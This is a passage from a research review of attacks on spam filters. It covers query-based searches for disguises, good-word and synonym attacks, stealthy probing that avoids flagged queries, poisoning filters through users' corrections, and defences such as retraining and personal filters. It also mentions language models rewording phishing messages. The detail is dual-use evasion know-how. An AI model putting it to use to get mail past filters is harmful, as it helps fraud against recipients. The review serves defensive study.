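In every setting, at least half the successful searches found a disguise that changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. A list of 1,000 random English words did about as well as the common ones. These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker could not start because no single word in the two messages changed the filter's decision. The filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which is more than most users would accept, and evading a more lenient filter would take fewer added words. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse, not to save queries, and their good-word experiments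 on the same mail used far fewer queries.

### Passing a filter without mapping it

An attacker can beat a filter without learning its weights. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends Lowd and Meek's results to any filter for which either the blocked messages or the passing ones form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The extension covers linear filters and detectors that flag any message outside a sphere drawn around normal mail. Such a detector is one simple way to build a personal filter.

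If the blocked set is convex, the attacker picks a distance from the desired message and tests messages that each differ from it in a single feature by that distance. If the filter blocks them all, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every message closer to the desired one. If one passes, the attacker has found a better disguise. Either result narrows the range in which the minimum distance can lie, and the attacker repeats the test in the middle of that range. With 1,000 features, and a known disguise at most 100 times the minimum distance away, six rounds of at most 2,000 queries each bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version, and a randomized method for the case where the passing set is convex, as with the sphere. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set, by contrast, can take exponentially many queries.

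They also prove that when the blocked set is convex, no method using fewer queries than there are features can guarantee, in the worst case, a disguise that changes the message almost as little as possible. For a filter with as many features as the Hotmail ones, that limit would be about 290,000 queries. But it applies to attackers who insist on so small a change. A criminal needs only a message that passes the filter and still persuades, and a language model may produce one on the first attempt.

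The theory also assumes advantages that real attackers may lack. The filter doesn't change during the search, and the attacker knows which features the filter uses and can produce any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues set aside the risk of detection, although they note that starting from the desired message makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

### Committing first and choosing at random

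A provider has to deploy a filter before anyone can probe it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore models filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The filter's designer moves first and chooses the weights that will do best after the sender responds. Earlier work assumed that both sides move at once and looked for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a filter designed that way loses its guarantee if the sender can test it beforehand.

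In one version of their game, the solution is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with a wider margin on the spam side. Training pushes spam far enough past the threshold that small changes do not bring it back under. They trained filters on 400 messages at a time from the oldest mail in each of four collections and tested them on later mail. Their best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Compared with a filter based on the Nash equilibrium, it was better in 16 and worse in 14. The gain over ordinary filters shrank with more training mail. None of the senders were responding to these filters, so the experiment shows that preparing for change helps with later spam, but it does not show that real spammers play the game as modelled.

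A Stackelberg filter is designed to work even if the sender knows everything about it. A defender can instead create a secret by making some of the filter's decisions at random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio study a game in which each attack brings the attacker a reward, minus a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus a penalty for false alarms. They find that the defender should generally randomize, but only needs to choose among rules that flag everything with a reward above some threshold.

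Suppose a request for a large payment is worth 10 to the attacker and a small one is worth 4, while detection subtracts 8 from the attacker's payoff. If the filter always flags large requests, the attacker switches to small ones, and the filter flags normal users' large requests for no benefit. At an equilibrium where the attacker makes both kinds of request and the filter never flags the small ones, both must have the same expected payoff. So 10 − 8q = 4, and the filter flags large requests with probability q = 0.75. The attacker may know this probability but cannot use it to predict whether a particular message will be flagged. Among the attacks that the filter flags only some of the time, the attacker chooses each in proportion to how often normal users do the same thing.

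Dritsoula and colleagues state that their model does not fit spam blocked before the user sees it, because the attacker in the model keeps the reward even when detected. It does suit, for example, a malicious app that has already made money by the time the app store removes it. If a mail filter makes a new random choice for each message, an attacker can improve the odds by sending more copies. With a 75% chance of blocking each one, at least one of four copies gets through 68% of the time. The best way to randomize depends on the model. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an analysis in which the defender should usually either randomize uniformly or not randomize at all.

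### Replacing one feature with another

A spammer who writes "money" instead of "cash" has changed two features, but the pitch is barely weaker. Lowd and Meek's cost function counts both changes and so overstates the spammer's difficulty. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik group features into classes whose members serve the attacker equally well, such as synonyms or misspellings, and assign little or no cost to a swap within a class.

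Filter designers often keep only the most telling words so that the filter doesn't learn chance patterns in its training data, but the spammer can freely use any synonym they leave out. Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on mail from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose email became public, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. The filters typically needed more features to do their best against a sender who tried to evade them than against a passive one. One remedy was to treat each class of synonyms as a single feature, so that "cash" and "money" count as the same word. This often beat earlier game-based filters on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. A more elaborate method, which optimized the filter against simulated attackers in a Stackelberg game, did best on all the data sets.

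Rewriting a message with a language model is the same operation on a much larger scale. The class now contains whole messages, such as every way of asking a bookkeeper to pay into a new account, and the attacker can switch between them with almost no effort. The defender can apply the same remedy at this scale by using a language model to treat every wording of that request as a single feature, and rewording no longer helps the attacker if the model recognizes every wording.

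Nelson and colleagues assign a high or even infinite cost to changing features that an attacker can't easily replace, such as the link in a spam message. When a language model reduces the cost of rewording to almost nothing, nearly all the cost of disguising a message comes from these features. A filter that relies on wording is then easy to evade, however many words it weighs.

Recent theory has started to give both sides language models. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the sender chooses the prompt for a model that writes phishing messages, and another model decides how the receiver responds. The worked example is a message to a professor that appears to come from the US National Science Foundation and sets a same-day deadline for correcting a grant application. The sender's model produces it with probability 0.94, and a cautious receiver ignores it with probability 0.73. These probabilities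 are assumed for illustration and do not measure how often such attacks succeed. The pretext requires little private knowledge: the professor's name, a field of research and a fair guess that the professor has applied for a grant.

### The price of a blocked test

Counting queries equally makes sense if each one costs the same, but a sender whose messages keep getting blocked may lose the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose counting flagged queries separately:

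cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Every query has a small cost, c₀. A flagged query has an additional cost, c_flagged, which may be very large if the query leads to a suspended account or a blocked address. Existing attacks are wasteful by this measure. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested several on image classifiers, at least half of each attack's queries were flagged.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries with the solution to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Suppose the boundary between passing and blocked lies at one of 1,000 points along a line. Repeatedly halving the range takes about ten queries, roughly half of them flagged. Moving up from the safe end one point at a time may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. An attacker who can risk two flagged queries can take large steps first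 and then small ones, and needs at most about 63 queries.

Stealthy attacks built this way needed between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, one needed 79, compared with 172 for the original attack. But the stealthy attacks also needed more unflagged queries. One needed only two to three times as many, while another needed 350 to 1,400 times as many, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs around 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) accounts for both costs with a search that favours unflagged queries but still allows some flagged ones. It lowered the total cost by up to 40% in some settings, also on images.

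Mail is less suited to these methods because the attacker can't add a hundredth of a word. In Lowd and Meek's search, each swap either passes or doesn't, and Debenedetti and colleagues see no easy way to make such yes-or-no tests stealthier. Suppose that half of the 261,000 queries in the median search with dictionary words are blocked, and the provider closes an account after ten blocked messages. The attacker would then need about 13,000 accounts. Even the median search with 1,000 common words against the maximum entropy filter would require 500 accounts.

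*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the few hundred flagged queries of a stealthy attack are plenty to alert a defender. That is plausible if they all come from one source. But an attacker with many stolen accounts may send only one or two flagged queries from each, and the defender then has to recognize that they belong to the same attack.

### Filters that remember past tests

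A filter can look for signs that someone is testing it, since testing small changes means sending many nearly identical messages. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and flagging suspicious sequences. They also described a way round this defence, called query blinding, in which the attacker transforms each query so that it no longer resembles the others but still yields useful information.

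Later results are mixed. *MalProtect* (2023) applied the idea to malware detection. Attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on average against detectors with no memory of past queries, and mostly more than 60% of the time against earlier defences with memory. Against MalProtect, their success rate peaked at about 18%. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted six standard attacks to four defences of this type. Before adaptation, the success rate against the best of these defences was close to zero. The best adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four. MalProtect was not among them, so its result remains untested against attacks of that kind.

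These defences also produce false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses how catching more attack queries means flagging more innocent ones. In mail, the innocent ones would include newsletters, receipts and meeting reminders, which arrive in thousands of nearly identical copies. A language model makes blinding easy because it can word the same test in fifty different ways. However, rewording makes the attacker's results less reliable, because a change of verdict may be due to the new wording and not to the detail under test. A filter that classifies by meaning can group the fifty versions together, but its verdicts will also depend less on wording, which makes the attacker's results more reliable.

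### Testing a filter that has private knowledge

With a global filter, the attacker can search once and use the result on every user. If a search takes 261,000 queries and the provider has a million users, that is about one query for every four users. If each user's filter also draws on a private store of past mail, the result no longer transfers to other users, and the attacker has only the few signs that leak from each victim. Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, which allow the attacker five or ten queries, are closer to this situation than Lowd and Meek's.

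However, only part of such a filter is private. The model, prompt and threshold may well be the same for every user. An attacker can use a language model to fill a test mailbox with years of invented correspondence for little money, then test how the filter treats a new bank account, an unfamiliar address or an urgent tone. These tests reveal the filter's rules but not the facts it applies them to in someone else's mailbox. If the attacker learns that the filter blocks any invoice with the wrong clerk's name, they still have to find out the right name.

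Facts like this are hard to find by searching. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes only two messages. The attacker has one and wants to send the other, but can find it only by a lucky guess or a search through exponentially many combinations. The bookkeeper's attacker, who can easily pass as a new customer but not as the supplier, is in a similar position. The filter blocks every wrong name, and no wrong name is closer than another to the right one, so the egg-dropping method doesn't help and the attacker has to guess.

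An attacker who has stolen one real invoice avoids most of the difficulty of learning a filter by testing it. Lowd and Meek show that if a filter passes only messages that meet a fixed list of conditions, an attacker who starts with one such message can find the whole list with one query per feature. In practice the attacker may need fewer queries, because they can copy the invoice and change only the account number. If the filter also checks the account number, the attacker has to find a different request.

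An attacker without a stolen invoice can hide the search by spreading the guesses over many firms, so that each personal filter receives only one odd message. Only a provider that compares mailboxes can connect those messages, so even a filter with good private data about its user benefits from a shared record of what other users' filters have blocked.

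## Laboratory attacks on statistical spam filters

Between 2004 and 2008, researchers attacked several word-counting filters to measure how much an outsider had to know to get past them. One of the first targets was a personal filter. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, ran two attacks on his own mail and summarized them in Virus Bulletin. In the first, the attacker added random words to a short spam without learning which copies arrived, and only 0.04% of them did.

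In the second attack, each message also contained a tracking image, a picture that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when the recipient opens the message. Whenever an image loaded, Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter, the attacker's, on the random words in that message. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam through.

The words that got spam past Graham-Cumming's filter included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a mailing list for Python programmers, guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Peters's filter didn't treat either word as innocent. This fits Graham's argument that each user's innocent words are private, because the attacker had to discover them for one victim at a time. Doing the same for a million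 recipients would take ten billion messages. The attack also fails if the mail program doesn't load images from strangers. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, welcomed a Windows update that made Outlook Express block images by default unless the sender was in the user's address book.

Montanaro (2004) pointed out in the same discussion that Graham-Cumming could have skipped the 10,000 messages and taken words from his own web pages and public posts, which spammers' programs already searched for email addresses. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this. Around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address online were "pure ham" to his filter, "ham" being the usual name for legitimate mail. He found the method less effective than the tracking images, but practical. In the earlier example of a spam with four incriminating words, three private words were enough to beat Graham's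 filter, so at a 40% success rate about eight guesses would be enough. This seriously weakens Graham's claim that spammers could not discover such words. But Graham-Cumming had published more than most people, and he did not report how many messages the public words got past the filter.

Peters had very rarely seen spammers use a trick that took even less effort. They sent the spam as a reply to something the target had posted publicly and quoted the whole post, which was almost certain to contain words that the target's filter associated with legitimate mail. Peters thought this was a poor way to sell anything, because people who open a reply to their own post and find an advertisement are more likely to get angry than to buy. Phishers have less of this problem because they can disguise their message as a real reply.

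### Common words against SpamBayes

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested an attacker who knew ordinary English but nothing about the recipient. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. Their test spam was a one-line advertisement for spyware removal, with a link. They added 10 to 400 random words to it from either a dictionary or a list of common English words, and made 1,000 versions for each number of added words.

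CRM114 blocked every version. SpamBayes, which can label a message "unsure" as well as spam or legitimate, did much worse. With 100 common words added, it accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate. With 100 dictionary words, it accepted none but was unsure about 978. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, as it still accepted 735 of the versions with 100 common words.

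The result surprised people on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, suspected that 3,000 public messages contained many more common words than one person's mail would. The test spam also had almost no headers, the lines at the top of an email that record details such as which servers it passed through. Real spam has headers, and filters of this kind make heavy use of them. Meyer (2004) objected that Wittel and Wu had mixed mail from different collections and had removed spammy words from their list of common ones.

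Meyer then repeated the experiment with the same sparse test message, first training SpamBayes on public mail and then on his own. The table shows how many of 1,000 versions SpamBayes accepted as legitimate, followed by how many it was unsure about.

| Common words added | Wittel and Wu, public mail | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, own mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / 984 | 319 / 674 | 0 / 343 |
| 100 | 943 / 57 | 781 / 219 | 0 / 495 |
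| 200 | 1,000 / 0 | 986 / 14 | 0 / 613 |
| 400 | 1,000 / 0 | 975 / 25 | 0 / 827 |

Meyer also tried two other ways of training on his own mail, and SpamBayes again accepted none of the versions. The missing headers can't explain the difference between Meyer's two columns, because the test message was the same in both. The most likely explanation, which Pitt suggested, is that common words are weaker evidence of legitimate mail in one person's mailbox than in a public collection. The sources of the training mail may also have contributed. Meyer's own spam and legitimate mail probably came from the same mailbox, while the public spam and legitimate mail came largely from different collections, which can distort what a filter learns.

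Meyer's test was informal and covered only one mailbox, but it comes closer to testing Graham's claim than the better-known experiments do. Training the filter on his own mail protected Meyer against an attacker who knew only general English. The protection was incomplete because some mail programs leave "unsure" messages in the inbox. Meyer also didn't test an attacker who had looked up his public posts.

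Other personal filters treated common words as stronger evidence of legitimate mail. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined the word counts of long-time POPFile users. Of the 100 most common English words, excluding those that POPFile ignores, 50% to 80% were more typical of users' legitimate mail than of their spam. Most of these words were only slightly more typical of legitimate mail, but POPFile counted every repetition separately. In one author's filter, each "one" multiplied the odds that a message was legitimate by 1.15, so a thousand copies multiplied them by about 10^62. POPFile had rated a pharmacy advertisement as spam at odds of 5,800 to 1, and the thousand copies were far more than enough to reverse that rating.

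Guillion and Graham-Cumming concluded that a spammer could succeed between 50% and 80% of the time by repeating any one common word. They inferred this rate from the word counts and demonstrated the attack on a single spam. POPFile could stop it by limiting how often a word counts in one message, and SpamBayes already counted each word only once. Still, because users' vocabularies overlap, only the rarer words in a personal filter can work as passwords.

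### Good words against a global filter

Lowd and Meek ran the most thorough of these experiments. Hotmail users volunteered to label some of their incoming messages as spam or legitimate, but each labelled too few to train a personal filter. Lowd and Meek therefore trained two global filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages from all the volunteers. They tested both on 10,000 later messages received by different users.

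These results do not test Graham's claim about one recipient's private words, because the words these filters treated as innocent were shared across many users' legitimate mail. An outsider is much more likely to guess those words.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek scaled each one's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how many words this took, with the number of test messages in brackets.

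| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Made blocking more likely | Made blocking more likely |
| Most frequent in Usenet discussions | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Frequent in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

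Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers were already doing it, so an unusual word was more likely to appear in spam than in a legitimate message. Adding common words helped, but it took so many that the message became very long.

In the best attack without feedback, the attacker ranked words by how much more often they appeared in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. Using a list based on Reuters news stories from 1987, the attacker needed only 112 words against naive Bayes, even though the filter had learned from Hotmail messages sent many years later. Against the maximum entropy filter, the attacker needed 735 words from the same list. An attacker who didn't know which filter to expect could have used Usenet discussions from 1992, which required 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek estimated all the figures for attacks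 without feedback from average word weights and did not count delivered messages.

An attacker who gets feedback from the filter begins much as in the search against linear filters, changing an accepted message one word at a time into a blocked one and stopping at the first version the filter blocks, which is only just spam. The attacker then adds each word in a dictionary separately to that version. If the filter accepts the result, the added word is a good one.

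This finds good words but doesn't show which are strongest. Suppose the barely blocked message scores 0.3 and the filter blocks anything above zero. "Regards", with a weight of −0.8, and "project", with a weight of −2.5, both get it through. To compare them, the attacker can first add a spammy word such as "mortgage", with a weight of 1.5, which raises the score to 1.8. "Regards" now lowers the score only to 1.0, so the message is blocked, while "project" lowers it to −0.7 and gets the message through. The attacker can repeat this with different spammy words to narrow the list to the strongest good words.

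The refined search took about 60,000 more queries than the simple one. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. By that reasoning, a bulk spammer would gain little from a search against one personal filter, but a criminal hoping to divert one large payment could justify many more tests if the victim's mailbox gave any feedback.

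Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to beat once the attacker could test it. Adding its strongest innocent word produced 63% of the score change needed to get the median spam through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a setting that discouraged large weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, though still fewer than against naive Bayes.

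A defender might look for the long list of unrelated words at the end of a message. Lowd and Meek expected attackers to evade this check by finding web pages that contain many of the right words or by having a language model write sentences that contain them. Language models in 2005 could not write such sentences well. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) revives the idea, turning such "magic words" into sentences to attack filters that are themselves language models.

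### Replacing suspicious words with synonyms

An attacker can also remove the words that make a message look like spam. In 2007, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated this in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* by replacing suspicious words with synonyms. They trained SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, on about 18,000 spams and 12,000 legitimate messages to find out which words it associated with spam. Their program looked up alternatives for each one in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Other software estimated which meaning each word had in its sentence, so that "car" would become "automobile" and not "cabin".

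Karlberger and colleagues applied the program to 100 spams from May 2007 and ran the results through three filters. In the most effective version, they also disguised some words that had no better synonym by changing a letter, such as "i" to "1".

| Filter | Original spams that got through | Rewritten spams that got through |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 32 |
| DSPAM | 25 | 56 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 |

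DSPAM relied mostly on word statistics and suffered most. SpamAssassin also checked links against lists of known spam sites, and a single listed link could add more than 10 points to a message's score when 5 were enough to block it. The attacker had changed the wording but left the link, so SpamAssassin often still caught the message. SpamAssassin's word statistics alone did much worse than the table suggests. Before the rewriting, 30% of the spams got the highest possible score from this part of the filter, and afterwards only 2% did.

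The attack depends on different users' filters treating the same words as suspicious. To check this, Karlberger and colleagues compared the 100 most common words in spam from different months of 2006. On average, between 79% and 81% of one month's words appeared in another month's list. This tests only half of the assumption, because a word's score in a personal filter also depends on the user's legitimate mail. For example, "mortgage" is suspicious in most mailboxes but ordinary in a mortgage broker's. The Gmail account was new, so it had no history of the user's own mail that might have helped the filter.

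The program could turn each spam into 992 different versions on average, but many read badly. It replaced "link" with "nexus" and "go" with "locomote", and changed a diet advertisement's "weight loss results" to "weight passing results". Karlberger and colleagues suggested having a person choose the versions that sounded reasonable, but modern language models remove most of that work.

### Poisoning a filter through its user's corrections

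A filter that learns from its user also learns from any spam the user reports. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, studied whether spammers could exploit this by filling their messages with ordinary words. They added 102 words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words to each spam message in Ling-Spam, the collection of linguistics mailing-list messages used in the game experiments.

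A naive Bayes filter trained on this mail caught slightly more spam than before, but also blocked more legitimate mail. Its precision, the share of blocked messages that were really spam, fell from 85% to 67%. Given the size of the collection, this means the filter wrongly blocked about 10% of legitimate messages, up from under 4%. A version that ignored uninformative words did better, but its precision still fell from 94% to 84%. A mailing list on one subject is only a rough substitute for a person's mail, although the paper's title mentions personalised filters.

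Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would do this in practice. A poisoned spam is more likely to be blocked than an ordinary one, so each spammer would rather leave the poisoning to competitors. A filter that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly. They proposed giving less weight to words that a stranger could guess, which would turn Graham's argument into a design rule, but they did not test the idea.

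Guillion and Graham-Cumming showed how a few messages could poison POPFile. They chose a genuine email in which a correspondent thanked the recipient, promised to look at something next week and wished him a nice weekend. They then sent three spams, each padded with 1,000 copies of one word, either "thanks", "next" or "end". POPFile let all three through, and the user corrected it by marking them as spam, as its instructions recommend. When they ran the genuine email through POPFile again, the filter blocked it.

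In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested poisoning on a larger scale in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They imagined an organization that trains SpamBayes every week or so on all its users' mail. They assumed that the attacker can write the body of a message but has little control over its headers, and that the organization correctly labels every attack message as spam. The training mail mixed spam and legitimate messages from Enron.

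The broad attack filled each message with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussions. When 101 such messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough for most users to give up on it. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the training mail, they contained over six times as many words as all the other messages combined. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message.

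Nelson and colleagues tested a targeted attack, which aims to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. They chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 messages containing guessed words to a mailbox of 5,000 emails. An attacker who guessed only 30% of an email's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time. Private knowledge helps the attacker here, but the attacker needs little of it, because an outsider in the same trade can predict many of the words in a business email.

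Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each new message before adding it to the training mail, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing their mistakes. In a preliminary test, it identified every dictionary attack message without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spams. It did not work against the targeted attack, which does damage only when the email it targets arrives. A second defence, which adjusted the filter's thresholds after an attack, protected legitimate mail but caused SpamBayes to label almost all spam as "unsure".

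They expected the attacks to work about as well on a personal filter. If so, an attacker could corrupt a personal filter with far fewer messages than a global one, a disadvantage that Graham did not discuss. One percent of the training mail is 100 messages for a mailbox of 10,000, but 100,000 for a provider with 10 million. The attacker would still find a personal filter harder to test than a global one.

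Spammers do not seem to have taken up these attacks. Mason, who had worked on the 2004 poisoning study, wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use them in the four years since.

### What feedback, knowledge and retraining were worth

In Lowd and Meek's experiment, feedback reduced the number of words an attacker needed from 112 to 29 against naive Bayes, and from 149 to 9 against maximum entropy. Feedback was useful but not essential, because general knowledge of English and spam was already enough to beat a global filter. Against Graham-Cumming's personal filter, the attack worked with feedback but was almost certain to fail without it. The easiest substitute for feedback in that case was knowledge of the victim, which was available in his public writing.

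Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They attacked each filter with spam containing words from a list of 1,000 good words, then retrained it on 5,000 messages whose spam had been altered in this way. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under the strongest attack than it had before.

| Filter | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 87% less | 1% more |
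| Maximum entropy | 99.9% less | 0.2% less |

The test favored the defender. The attacker kept using the same word list after the filter had learned it, and Lowd and Meek gave the new examples whatever weight worked best on the test mail. They wrote that they assumed, "and hope!", that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) describes a 2005 test by Webb and colleagues of four filters on about a million messages. Accuracy fell from as high as 98% to between 50% and 75% when spam included passages of legitimate mail, and improved after the filters trained on such messages. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed dividing each message into parts and blocking it if any part looked like spam. This was more robust than judging the message as a whole, but it requires a part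 that looks like spam, and a forged invoice may not have one.

Retraining helps most when the defender sees many attacks. A large provider can collect thousands of copies of a new spam within hours, while one user may see two or three. Hotmail's volunteers had not labelled enough mail even to train personal filters. Making a personal filter learn faster from a few examples would reduce this disadvantage, but would also let an attacker poison it with fewer messages. Retraining may come too late against a fraud written for one recipient, because a bookkeeper may pay after the first message that gets through.

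## Experiments comparing filters with and without the user's own mail

A shortage of labelled mail handicaps a personal filter even when nobody is attacking it. Segal's *Combining global and personal anti-spam filtering* (2007) compared, at IBM, a single filter trained on many users' mail with filters trained on each user's own. The global filter easily outperformed the personal ones, and combining them gave a modest further improvement. According to Sculley and Cormack's *Going Mini*, Segal's personal filters used naive Bayes, which is close to Graham's method. Few users will sort thousands of messages by hand to train a filter, as Graham did.

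### One person's labels and everyone's

*Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) used 3.2 million labelled emails from more than 400,000 users, an average of about seven per user. A few users labelled a great deal of mail, but most labelled little or none. A purely personal filter can only guess how to classify mail for a user with no labels.

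Attenberg and colleagues trained shared and personal weights together. Their filter enters every word twice, once as itself and once with the recipient's identity attached. Suppose "mortgage" has a shared weight of +1.5. A mortgage broker keeps marking mail about mortgages as legitimate, so the broker's own copy of the word acquires a weight of −2.0. The word then lowers a message's spam score by 0.5 for the broker and raises it by 1.5 for a user who has never labelled anything.

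With 40 million distinct words and 400,000 users, a separate weight for each pair of word and user could require 16 trillion weights. The "hashing trick" avoids storing them all by using a fixed formula to assign each word, and each pair of word and user, to one of about four million slots. Everything in a slot shares one weight. This does little harm because most pairs never occur or carry no information.

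In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) broke down the results of this experiment by how many messages each user had labelled. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of legitimate mail. The combined filter let through 30% less spam than a global filter on average, and up to 65% less for the users who had labelled most. Users who had labelled nothing still received almost 20% less. Weinberger and colleagues think this is because the personal weights absorb other users' unusual preferences, which leaves the shared weights closer to what most people consider spam. They did not publish absolute error rates, so it is unclear how much spam the 30% represents.

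The personal weights also protect against some deliberate mislabelling. A spammer can open accounts with a provider and mark spam as legitimate to mislead a global filter. Attenberg and colleagues simulated a version of this on a public collection by giving 20% or 40% of users random labels. With enough slots, the combined filter clearly outperformed the global one.

The personal part of such a filter can be very small. Sculley and Cormack added 2 to 64 features, each a four-character string, to a university's ordinary SpamAssassin filter. They trained these "mini-filters" on 3,000 to 10,000 messages labelled by ordinary people, who got 4% to 16% of the labels wrong. On two of three public collections, the best combinations did as well as the strongest filter that used every available feature. Each collection held several people's mail, which Sculley and Cormack considered similar enough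 to stand in for one user's. They did not test a sender trying to evade the filter, and Li and Vorobeychik's results suggest that a filter with so few features would do badly against one.

*Robust Online Multi-Task Learning with Correlative and Personalized Structures* (2017) reports a similar benefit from combining shared and personal learning. On 7,068 emails from four users, the combination consistently beat both a global model and a purely personal one.

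### A personal filter that beat global ones

Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, got the opposite result from Segal. They compared personal filters with three established global filters on both the test collection from a 2008 spam-filtering contest and nine months of one person's private mail. For each comparison, they set the personal filter's threshold so that it wrongly flagged the same share of legitimate mail as the global filter.

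| Global filter and mail | Legitimate mail flagged | Spam missed by global filter | Spam missed by personal filter with user's labels | Spam missed by best personal filter without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop plugin, contest mail | 0.63% | 6.64% | 0.04% | 0.29% |
| Webmail service, private mail | 4.24% | 0.81% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| SpamAssassin, private mail | 0.25% | 16.70% | 0.65% | 18.86% |

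The personal filter in the fourth column needed few labels because it requested them only for messages that were hard for it to classify. It used at most 1,000 labels on the contest mail (under 1% of the messages) and 3,843 on the private mail.

The filters in the last column learned from the global filter's verdicts, with no labels from the user. A personal filter trained this way can be more accurate than the global filter if the global filter's mistakes look random. For example, the desktop plugin missed any spam that nobody had yet reported, but a personal filter trained on many similar messages that the plugin had blocked could catch it. SpamAssassin's mistakes came partly from its rules about wording, and a personal filter can learn both the rules and the mistakes. Even so, adding a personal filter's score to SpamAssassin's reduced the missed spam from 16.70% to 9.13%.

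The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Segal's global filter had learned from the labels of a large population, while Cormack and Mojdeh's global filters used no feedback on the test mail. Their personal filter also used a stronger learning method than naive Bayes. Together the results suggest that a user's own mail helps a filter a lot if the filter can get about a thousand well-chosen labels. Some of that benefit doesn't come from private knowledge, though. The private mailbox received about 38 spams for every legitimate message, so its filter also had many chances to learn which spam campaigns reached that address.

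### Mail that recipients disagree about

Some personalization helps only because people want different mail. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, studied messages that some recipients call spam and others want, such as a shop's monthly advertisement to past customers. They searched 2.7 million messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers for groups of near-identical messages. At least 8% of the mail belonged to groups that between 20% and 80% of recipients had labelled spam. A filter that gives everyone the same verdict on such a message must be wrong for at least a fifth of its recipients, or about 1.6% of all mail.

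Chang and colleagues' remedy does not look at what the user's past mail contained. It records only the share of each user's mail that is spam, and uses this to set a personal threshold:

user's threshold = common threshold − log (user's odds of spam)

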